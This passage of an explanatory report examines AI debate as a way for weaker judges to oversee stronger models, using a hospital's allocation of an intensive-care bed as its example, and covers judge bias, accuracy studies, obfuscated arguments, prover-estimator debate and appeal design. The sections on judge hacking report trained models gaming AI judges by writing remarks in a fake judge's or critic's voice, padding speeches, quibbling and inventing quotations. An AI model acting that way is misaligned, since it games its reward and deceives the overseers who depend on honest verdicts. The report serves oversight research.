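| Using a panel of different judges | weakens quirks that few of them share | whoever chose the pool |
| Letting the families strike judges | removes the most one-sided judges | whoever chose the pool |
| Drawing judges at random | stops anyone choosing a judge to suit the case | whoever chose the pool |

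The first three safeguards suppress bias and take little work, and outsiders can check them without having an opinion on who should get the bed. Keeping out the influence of style takes more work. One could rewrite both debaters' speeches to the same length and in the same plain language before the judge reads them, but whoever does the rewriting, person or model, could favour one side.

The last four rows mostly concern preconceptions, and their safeguards leave the problem with whoever picked the model or the pool. More sophisticated ways of picking judges do the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained predictors of which of ten models would agree with human experts about a given text, then built a new panel for each text from the models most likely to agree. On summaries and answers to questions, these panels matched the experts better than fixed panels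 did, and they did best with about five to eight members. To use this method for the bed, the hospital would first have to decide whose judgments count as expert. The method would then pick the models most likely to agree with that group, whether surgeons or disability campaigners, and rate that panel the most reliable.

Random drawing looks more useful once we separate two kinds of influence. Whoever chooses the pool of judges influences every verdict a little, while whoever chooses the judge for a particular case can decide that case. A hospital can eliminate the second kind by fixing the pool, the judges' prompts and the rule for combining votes before the two patients arrive, publishing them, and then drawing the judges by lot. It could still pack the pool with judges who favour survival, but it would have to do so without knowing which patients would lose, and anyone could inspect the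 pool. The families might object that the pool has too many doctors, and the hospital would have to answer them.

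## How accurate are the verdicts, and what does accuracy mean for a value question?

A judge drawn fairly from a balanced pool still knows only what she has read. Leventhal's accuracy rule requires decisions to rest on good information and informed opinion. Debate can supply both because each debater can win by exposing the other's errors and omissions.

Suppose the debater for the second patient says that she has a 70% chance of surviving if she gets the bed, while the first patient has only 40%. Both figures are true. The other debater then adds the two figures that its opponent left out. (All four are made up.)

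| | Survives with the bed | Survives without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient who arrived first | 40% | 10% |
| Patient likelier to survive | 70% | 50% |

The expected number of survivors is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 if the second patient gets the bed and 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 if the first patient does. A judge who wants to save as many lives as possible should now choose the first patient, though nobody has lied. A single consultant arguing for the second patient would have had no reason to mention the right-hand column.

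Debate helps in this way only if the opponent knows the missing figures and the judge understands why they matter. On questions with an answer key, researchers can measure how often that happens.

### Early experiments hid the text from the judge

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters claimed different digits and took turns choosing the pixels.

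The first attempts with people arguing about written passages, in 2022, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, perhaps because the debates lasted only one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results in 2023. The questions concerned short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, who led the experiment. Debaters had read the story, but judges saw only the excerpts that debaters quoted, which the software certified as real. Judges had unlimited time and could ask questions. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Human debaters produced this gain, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

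In 2024 Khan and colleagues got similar gains with AI debaters on the same kind of hidden story. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time with a debate. For human judges the figures were 60% and 88%. Consultancy helped less than debate.

These figures come from a situation that suits debate. The debaters had a story that the judge did not have, and a quotation was either in it or not. Part of the gain may therefore come from debaters finding the relevant passage rather than from the judge reasoning better about it. The advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves.

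Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding maths, coding and logic questions, where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with judges answering alone, debate helped reliably only on the hidden-text questions, and results on the others were mixed. Every debater won more often when assigned the correct answer, though the gap between strong and weak debaters was small on questions without a hidden text. The researchers called these results a "weakly positive indication" for debate.

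In the bed debate, the hidden text would be the medical notes. A judge who can't read them can still learn a lot from two debaters who quote them accurately. If she can read them but has trouble understanding what they imply, the early experiments give less reason for confidence.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps in this harder situation. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

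They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. For each kind of verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), let P be the share of such verdicts that were right, and R the share of such solutions that the judge identified. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because she never catches a wrong one.

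| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
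| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to verify. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said and stop checking. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions (by 7 to 10 points). They rejected about as many right ones as before.

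In the three successful pairs, rounds after the critic's first objection rarely changed the verdict. The verdict at that point matched the verdict after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that five pairs is a small number from which to infer a rule, and they have since described the rule differently. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later write-up with added maths problems, reports that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. A hospital relying on the gap between critic and judge would look for a better critic, while one relying on the threshold would look for a better judge. The five pairs don't show which is right, because the critic's lead and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent in each pair.

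A wider gap between debaters and judge also makes debate less successful. Elasky and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared four kinds of oversight game between models. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judge hacking in training

Everything so far concerns debaters that were not trained on the verdicts. Training matters more because that is when debaters learn to exploit flaws in the judge.

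Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small models on school maths problems without an opponent. He rewarded them when a fixed AI judge with no answer key marked their solutions correct.

| Judge | Solutions accepted, before → after | Solutions correct, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
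| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

These rows are for the smaller of his two models, after 150 steps of training. When he used the answer key as the reward, the larger model improved by about five points but the smaller one did not detectably improve, so the flat 33% in the first row may partly reflect the short training run. Weaker judges were fooled more. The mistakes that judges accepted were often easy to miss. In one, the larger model correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge approved.

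*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, reports the effect of training a model with an opponent. The researchers trained a model on competition-style maths problems in two roles. As solver it wrote a solution, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers kept the answer key out of the training and used it only for monitoring.

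Without a critic, the solver soon learned to hack the judge by writing remarks in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but didn't fall back. At its best it reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy didn't fall back, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training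 the model without a critic, and stopping late would lose far more than two points.

The critic hacked the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by making longer and longer speeches, because the judge favored length. The researchers stopped this with a limit of 50 to 150 words, though they think debate training leads to hacking by default unless someone restricts the players. Even within the limit, the critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording as well as to point out real gaps. In some runs the researchers instructed it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but it quibbled just as much because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution.

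They then weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts again, although the replies included words in all capitals and accusations. This is one reason not to conclude from Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained debaters that rebuttals are useless. A rebuttal may help most once a critic has learned to bluff.

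Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, which the DeepMind researchers describe as concurrent with theirs. The solver's accuracy also rose, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers think the difference arose partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, on which their model had little left to learn.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment imitated training with little compute by having a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, then working out which it would submit if it drew ten and kept the one most likely to win. On coding problems with only a judge, choosing solutions this way raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem, and also choosing the critic's best objections made no measurable difference. At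 DeepMind, however, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. One possible explanation is that a solver trained for thousands of steps has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while picking the best of ten solutions doesn't allow for that, but 28 questions are too few to tell.

### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

So far the critic has failed because the judge didn't listen or because the critic bluffed. An honest, well-trained critic can also lose because it can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

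A debater might claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the opponent knows that one of the claims is false. To find out which one, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

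If only one of 100 ranges contains the flaw and the opponent must guess which to challenge, it picks a range without the flaw 99 times in 100. The first debater then defends a true claim and wins. If the opponent guesses right, the first debater can split that range into another 100, so the opponent's chance of guessing right twice is one in 10,000. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and the first debater can make one without knowing where the flaw is.

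(A judge who trusts the quick test could ignore the debate. The example stands for questions on which the opponent's reasons for doubt are too complicated for the judge to follow.)

A medical forecast could have the same structure. Suppose the 70% survival estimate depends on a hundred small adjustments for age, blood results and other illnesses. The first patient's debater may have good evidence that the final figure is too high but be unable to say which adjustment is wrong. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on refuting a lie being easier than telling one, but here refuting it is much harder.

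### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The opponent, called the estimator, has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of finding the flaw.

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, q of them, that together would let the judge decide the main one.
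2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim and repeats the steps, with rewards in every round, until a claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly.

In the example, the estimator gives each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor. If the judge treats these risks as independent, the chance that all 100 claims hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover hasn't established that the number is prime. To win, the prover must find a range where the 99% estimate is wrong. It doesn't know where the factor is, so whichever range it picks will contain no factor about 99 times in 100, matching the estimate. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimator's figure is off by at most 1/q², which is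 one in 10,000 here.

The general proof uses an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability. The estimator needs only probabilities that a prover with limited computing power can't tell apart from the truth. An estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can find them.

The protocol can put honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose the number really is prime and the prover makes the same argument. A dishonest estimator can still say 99% for each range, and the judge still arrives at 37%. The prover can object that 99% is too low, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the objection is hard to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume stability, meaning that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold isn't stable,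 but an argument that rests on three separate studies, any one of which would be enough, is much closer to it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits the protocol with progress on a problem that had cast doubt on debate's promise for very complex questions. The guarantee also assumes that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly and that training produces debaters who play close to their best. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the protocol using long reading tasks with checkable answers. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they report that the incentives were misaligned in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet provide a working training method.

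### What anyone can check about the bed

All of these results depended on an answer key, or at least on a claim that is true or false. The debate about the bed contains some claims that are true or false and some that are neither.

| Claim in the debate | Can anyone check it? |
| --- | --- |
| The first patient arrived three hours earlier | yes, in the admission record |
| The second patient has a 70% chance with the bed | only over many patients, since about 70 in every 100 given that figure should survive |
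| The first patient has a 10% chance without the bed | with difficulty, since patients refused a bed may differ from those who got one |
| Survival estimates run too low for disabled patients | yes, by comparing predicted with actual survival |
| Three hours' wait should not outweigh ten points of survival | no |
| A hospital should treat the queue as binding | no |

In OpenAI's description of the original proposal, debaters who disagree can focus on ever simpler factual disputes until one is simple enough for a person to judge. That works for the holiday example, where the dispute narrows to whether a passport will arrive in time, and the answer settles the debate because nobody wants a holiday they can't take. The bed debate can narrow just as far, to whether three hours in the queue matter more than ten points of survival. The judge can understand that question, but she can't answer it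 by looking up a fact.

A small formula separates the two parts. Let g be the number of extra lives, in expectation, that the hospital saves by giving the bed to the second patient, and let t be the gain a judge requires before she will override the queue. She gives the bed to the second patient if

g > t.

Evidence can correct doctors who are wrong about g, but nobody can look up t. In the example at the start of the section, a judge who heard only the second debater's figures might take g to be 70 − 40 = 30 points. The full figures give 80 − 90 = −10 points. Every judge whose t is from 0 to 30 points reverses her verdict when she hears the missing figures, without changing her values.

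The factual and value questions aren't fully separate here. "Survives" could mean leaving hospital alive, living another year, or living another twenty, and the choice may change which patient has the better chance. A debater who picks the measure has already made part of the value judgment. Still, the judge can ask the debaters for all three figures, so she at least sees that there was a choice.

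The lack of an answer key is most harmful in training. The DeepMind researchers could see that their solver was hacking the judge because they knew which solutions were correct. If debaters train on questions like the bed example, a rising win rate won't reveal whether they are finding better reasons or better tricks. The researchers also warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

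One partial remedy would be to mix in questions that have an answer key and track how often the judge gets them right. When the DeepMind team trained on a smaller set of problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same across questions. If so, a trick that debaters learn on the bed question should show up on the maths problems too. But the check would miss any trick that works only on value questions, such as an appeal to the judge's guilt.

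### Testing the premises

The most solid test of a single verdict is whether its factual premises are accurate. A hospital could have people who took no part in the debate list every factual claim in the transcript, check each one and report the share that was true. They should also look for omissions, because a debater can mislead with true figures. The hospital could then give the judge the corrected facts and see whether the verdict changes. This shows which errors matter, since an error that moves g from 30 to 25 affects only judges whose t lies between those numbers.

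Experiments with answer keys apply fairly directly here. For example, Carro and colleagues found that human judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

A debate can pass this test completely without addressing the hard part, which is how to weigh the claims. A developer who rewards debaters for true premises also gives them a reason to shift their persuasive effort to the weighing, which nobody measures. The hospital might then announce that 98% of the claims were true, and the families would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the verdict was 98% reliable.

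### Comparing verdicts with considered judgment

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "considered judgments" for judgments that people make calmly, with adequate information and no stake in the result. A hospital could collect such judgments by giving a group of people the full facts about past cases and several days to consider and discuss them, then asking who should have got the bed. If debate works, a judge who reads a short debate should usually agree with the group, which had far more time.

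Disagreement among those people limits what the hospital can learn from the comparison. Suppose 60% of them would choose the patient who is more likely to survive. Any fixed verdict then matches the choice of at most 60% of them, and two people drawn at random agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The test works better across many cases, because the hospital can check whether debate verdicts lean towards survival in the same cases as the group does, and by about as much.

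A large majority would not settle the matter either, because careful people can agree and be wrong. In the early 1960s a committee of citizens in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get scarce dialysis treatment. Its members took the task seriously, but they considered things like income, marital status and churchgoing, which most people now find shocking. If debates were scored by how well they matched the committee's judgment, one that repeated its mistake would score perfectly, and one that departed from it would score low whether its verdict was better or worse.

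The comparison is also weakest on questions too complicated for people to judge unaided, where debate is most needed. The considered judgments on those questions are either missing or came from people who needed the same help.

### Adding arguments until the verdict settles

The remaining test needs no outside standard. After the verdict, the hospital has new debaters look for arguments that nobody has made, shows them to the judge, and records whether she changes her mind. A verdict that keeps flipping probably depends on where the debate happened to stop. Irving's formula contains the same idea, since the first debater wins only if no possible reply would turn the judge. (Whether a family can have the verdict reopened is a separate question, about appeals.)

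As with consistency, a steady verdict may only mean that the judge is stubborn or has fallen for the same trick each time. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, verdicts hardly changed after the critic's first objection, and the judges were about as good as their critics at spotting errors. Those critics were far from perfect, so some of the unchanged verdicts were wrong.

A judge is sometimes right to change her verdict. She should reconsider if she hears that the first patient has only a 10% chance without the bed, but not if she hears the same point again in bolder language. The hospital would have to sort the changed verdicts by what caused them. If the new argument contains a fact, someone can check it. If it contains a consideration, such as the unfairness of penalising a patient for an existing disability, people will disagree about whether it should have changed her mind, and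 that will be a disagreement about who should get the bed.

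## Can a wrong verdict be corrected on appeal?

Suppose the judge gives the last intensive-care bed to the patient who is more likely to survive. Twenty minutes later, a nurse notices that that patient's 70% survival estimate came from another patient's notes. Neither debater could have pointed out the mix-up, because neither knew about it. Leventhal's correctability rule requires that someone can still change the verdict.

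AI debates allow some correction before the verdict, when a debater rebuts a claim or the judge asks a question. After the verdict, correction requires a new debate, a different judge, a larger panel or a person with the authority to overrule the result.

### Corrections before the verdict

Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could point out problems as well as question the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), AI debaters could give up particular claims but had instructions never to give up their answer. Carro and colleagues also forbade their debaters to concede. If the debater for the patient who arrived first learned that the patient had refused intensive care, it could admit this under the 2023 rules but would still have to argue for giving him the bed.

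The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* were stricter. The judge had to rule only on the solver's original answer, so a solver that fixed its own mistake during the exchange still lost. This rule makes sense in training, because the trained model will later give its first answer without a debate. But it gives the solver a reason to defend a mistake instead of admitting it.

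*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing, and the judge checks the consensus they reach. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method looks promising for a factual question and a weak judge. If it were used to decide who gets the bed, one patient would lose his advocate as soon as the two models agreed.

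### Published debate protocols stop at the verdict

Searches of recent research papers found no AI debate protocol with an appeal stage, though they may have missed one. *Verdict* (2025), a software library for building AI judges, includes an example of the standard debate, which ends when the judge picks a winner.

The closest example is *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of civil lawsuits in which AI agents play the lawyers and judges. After the first judgment, one party appeals. Lawyers for both sides draft written positions from the judgment, the reasons for appeal and any new material, and a second judge holds another hearing and gives the final judgment. A debate designer could copy this sequence almost unchanged, but simulating an appeal doesn't show that the second judgment is better than the first.

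There is a little evidence on whether models can assess appeals. *AppellateGen* (2026) tests how well models write appeal judgments, using an AI judge to score them. Four legal experts reviewed 50 of the cases, and their agreement with the AI judge about reversals was 0.452, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial, but by the usual convention it is moderate.

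### Why courts let the loser appeal

An appeal takes time and money, and the money could instead go toward a better first trial. The legal economist Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals can still be worthwhile because the losing party often knows whether the court made a mistake. If mostly wronged parties appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only some of the cases. This is also why appeals are left to the loser, since the higher court would have to study every case to find the errors itself.

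The argument depends on who appeals and on how good the second decision is. Let

- e be the share of first verdicts that are wrong,
- a and b be the shares of wrong and right verdicts that somebody appeals,
- r and s be the shares of those appealed verdicts, wrong and right respectively, that the appeal judge reverses.

Then

final error = e(1 − a·r) + (1 − e)·b·s.

Suppose that 30% of first verdicts are wrong, that losers appeal 80% of the wrong verdicts and 50% of the right ones, and that the appeal judge reverses 60% of the wrong verdicts appealed and 20% of the right ones. The final error rate is 0.30 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.60) + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.156 + 0.070 = 0.226. The first term is the wrong verdicts that survive, and the second is the right verdicts that the appeal overturns. Appeals reduce the error rate by about a quarter.

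If the appeal judge shares most of the first judge's errors, so that r is 0.20 and s is 0.15, the final error is 0.252 + 0.0525 = 0.3045, slightly worse than with no appeal.

AI judges often make the same errors, as the panel experiments showed. In a second sample from Rao and Callison-Burch, three language models repeated another decision model's most confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with the 121 expected if their errors were independent. An appeal to one of those models would have corrected about 13% of the errors instead of 52%. Appeals would probably correct a larger share of ordinary mistakes, which the first judge is less sure of.

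Appeals help only if e·a·r is larger than (1 − e)·b·s, which depends on the first judge as well as the second. With the better appeal judge above, appeals help only when the first judge is wrong more than about 17% of the time. If the first judge is wrong just 10% of the time, the same appeals raise the error rate to 14.2%, because there are many more right verdicts that could be wrongly reversed. When the first judge is good, appeals help only if the appeal judge is very good or very reluctant to reverse.

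### How often appeal courts reverse

American appeal courts are more reluctant to overturn findings of fact than rulings on law. They decide questions of law afresh, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) that they often have the final say on those questions because the Supreme Court decides so few cases. They may set aside a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous.

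Most of these appeals also take less work than a trial. According to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*, the federal appeals courts decided 76.2% of their 24,318 cases on written briefs alone in the year to September 2025, and the full court sat in only 42. The reversal rates below come from U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* for the same year, Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, and older figures that Shavell (2010) collected in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*.

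| Court | Does it choose its cases? | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal appeal courts, 2025 | no | 7.9% |
| The same, private civil cases without prisoners | no | 11.5% |
| US state courts, older study | no | 28% |
| US state courts, older study | yes | 52% |
| US Supreme Court, 2024 term | yes | 74.6% |
| French appeal courts, 2004 | no | 51% |
| French supreme court, 2004 | no | 18% |

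The 7.9% reversal rate is a low estimate because U.S. Courts counts partial reversals as affirmances. French appeal courts reconsider the facts, while the French supreme court looks only at the law. This may be one reason their rates differ so much. They also hear different cases.

None of these figures measures r or s, because a reversal rate counts both the wrong verdicts an appeal corrects and the right ones it spoils. In the example above, the good appeal judge reverses 36% of the appeals and the bad one 17%. The bad judge's appeals do slight harm, but a hospital that saw only the 17% might think the judge was reversing a reasonable share of verdicts. To estimate r and s, the hospital would have to run appeals on questions with known answers.

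One traditional reason appeal courts defer to trial judges on facts is that the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeal judges did not. A debate designer shouldn't copy this deference without considering whether the reasons for it apply. In an AI debate, both judges read the same transcript, so the second can assess the facts just as well, and can also check them against records the first didn't have.

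*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes an AI system for sellers' appeals on an online shopping platform. In 27 test cases, 19 appeals succeeded. The successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 in the cases where the original decision stood. The extra investigation may have uncovered the errors, or reviewers may document a reversal more thoroughly. If the extra investigation did uncover the errors, an appeal judge who only rereads the debate will miss many of them.

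### Kleros and its growing juries

Kleros is an online arbitration service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, give the example of Alice in France, who hires Bob in Guatemala to build a website and then refuses to pay because she thinks the work is poor. The system draws three jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret.

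A party who is unhappy with the result can appeal. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so the panels have 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 members. The appeal fee must cover the pay of every new juror. If each juror costs $10 (a made-up figure), the first appeal costs $70 and the fourth costs $630. Few disputes go that far, but the possibility of further appeals makes bribery expensive, because someone who has bribed three jurors may have to bribe seven and then fifteen. Aragon's *Appeals*, the help page of a similar service, lists panels of 9, 27 and 81.

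In disputes about entries on curated lists, Kleros requires the loser of the last round to deposit three times the jurors' fees and the winner to deposit twice the fees, which would be $210 and $140 for the first appeal. If only one side pays, it wins without a vote. Anyone may contribute to either deposit, and contributors to the eventual winner make a profit, so a poor party with a strong case may find backers.

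Some of this would suit AI debate. Three model judges could decide first, with appeals going to seven and then to a group of people. An organisation for disabled patients could pay for an appeal that a family couldn't afford. But a hospital couldn't tell a family that their father has lost the bed because they missed a payment.

The growing panels also help less when the jurors make the same mistakes. Lesaege and colleagues propose a partial fix for a future version. If a vote is so lopsided that another panel from the same pool would almost certainly agree, the appeal goes to a different, broader court. After a 14–1 vote by models, a hospital could send the appeal to people instead of to 31 more models.

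Broader courts have less expertise, so Kleros has a rule that jurors in its most general court should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skill to judge the case and see no evidence of bribery or other attacks. Kleros gives the example of a translation dispute, where jurors who don't know Korean can't assess a Korean translation. Similarly, a panel of laypeople could check whether the bed debate was honest and leave the survival estimates to doctors.

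Kleros pays jurors at every level according to the result of the final appeal. Those who voted for the eventual winner share the fees and take tokens from those who didn't. A juror therefore does best by voting as she expects the last panel to vote. That vote is usually close to her honest opinion in the case of Bob's website, but in the case of the bed it may just be the popular answer.

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of reversal leads human judges to make better decisions in the first place, so many appeals are never needed. A model judge whose training has finished lacks this incentive because a reversal has no consequences for it. A developer could train it on the appeal panel's decisions, but it would then learn the panel's biases along with its good judgment.

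### Who may appeal, and at what cost?

Shavell's argument assumes that wronged losers appeal more often than other losers. A debater trained only to win has no reason to behave this way. If appealing carries no penalty, it can only improve the loser's result, so the loser of every debate will appeal, whether or not the verdict was wrong. Both appeal rates, a and b, are then 1.

The table shows the final error for the two appeal judges in the earlier example, with 30% of first verdicts wrong.

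| Who appeals | Share of verdicts appealed | Better judge (r = 0.6, s = 0.2) | Judge with shared errors (r = 0.2, s = 0.15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 80% of wronged losers, 10% of others | 31% | 17.0% | 26.3% |
| 80% of wronged losers, 50% of others | 59% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| Every loser | 100% | 26.0% | 34.5% |

Sorting appeals well matters about as much as having a good appeal judge. When appeals are well sorted, even an appeal judge that shares the first judge's errors helps somewhat.

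A fee can sort appeals. In his *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell explains how. Let Rc be what a loser can expect to gain from appealing a wrong verdict, Rn what a loser can expect to gain from appealing a right one, and c the cost of an appeal. If Rc > Rn, one can always choose a fee f so that

Rc > c + f > Rn,

and then only wronged losers appeal. Suppose a win is worth 100 points to a debater. With the better appeal judge, an appeal is worth 60 points after a wrong verdict and 20 after a right one. Any price between 20 and 60 works, so a designer who charges 40 has plenty of room for error. With the other judge, the appeal is worth 20 or 15 points, and the price has to fall in that narrow gap.

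Shavell says in the 2010 article that courts would struggle to set such fees, because they don't know what a reversal is worth to each party, and that high fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to an appeal. The first problem hardly arises for debaters, because the designer sets their rewards. But a debater also has to estimate its chance of winning the appeal. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* tested copies of the same model against each other and found them overconfident, even though each copy's true chance of winning must be 50%. A debater that mistakes a 20% chance for a 45% chance will give up the 40 points to appeal a correct verdict. Training with the fee in place might reduce this overconfidence, since the debater would keep losing points.

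A limit on unsuccessful appeals can have the same effect as a fee. Professional tennis players used to get a fixed number of line-call challenges per set and lost one only when they were wrong. A debater allowed five unsuccessful appeals per hundred debates would appeal mainly when it expected to persuade the appeal judge. If it has learned to fool that judge, fees and limits will select the appeals in which the deception works.

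The families need a different arrangement. They shouldn't pay, and they have only one case, so a yearly allowance wouldn't work for them. They will nearly always appeal, as most people would for a dying parent. But they can offer information. The daughter of the patient who arrived first may know that he climbed stairs easily last week, while his notes describe him as frail. The hospital could ask her to write one page on what was wrong, with help from staff if she wants it, and have someone read it immediately.

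Shavell's 2010 article analyses this sort of quick screening. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. With these figures, society does best to drop cases whose initial chance of reversal is below about 23%, review those between 23% and 69% first, and send the rest straight to a full appeal. He suggests letting appellants choose between the review and the full appeal, which no legal system he knows of allows. Screening saves little if the appeal is another debate between models, but a lot if the appeal takes an hour of a senior doctor's time.

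Wang and colleagues cite research in which rejected loan applicants cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In the case of the intensive care bed, an appeal is useful only if it is fast. A second debate can finish before either patient is moved. Once one of them is in the bed, reversing the verdict means taking that patient out of intensive care, which many doctors would refuse to do even if the first verdict was wrong.

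Edward Schwartz raised another difficulty. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge could infer from the appeal that the verdict was wrong and reverse it without reading anything, and then every loser would appeal. Shavell replied in 1996 that judges decide on what happened at the trial, and that law teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for reversing. An AI judge might make the inference without mentioning it. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the new judge a new debate and no information about the old one.

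### Grounds of appeal on a value question

So far, a "wrong" verdict has meant one that differs from a known answer. The bed case has no known answer, so what could the losing family complain about?

The losing side could appeal on the ground that it disagrees with the judge. Suppose 60% of the possible judges would choose survival after hearing the arguments and 40% would choose the patient who arrived first. The hospital draws a judge at random, the loser always appeals, and a second judge, also drawn at random, decides again. Survival still wins 60% of the time, because the appeal only repeats the draw. The two judges disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, so nearly half of the first verdicts change, but the overall result is no better.

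Other grounds do better, because someone can check them without deciding who should get the bed:

- A claim the judge relied on was false, or an important fact was missing.
- Something was wrong with the procedure, for example that the verdict flips when the speeches come in the other order, or that the judge had a stake in the result.
- Nobody raised a consideration that the family thinks important.
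- The hospital decided an earlier, similar case the other way and gave no reason for the difference.

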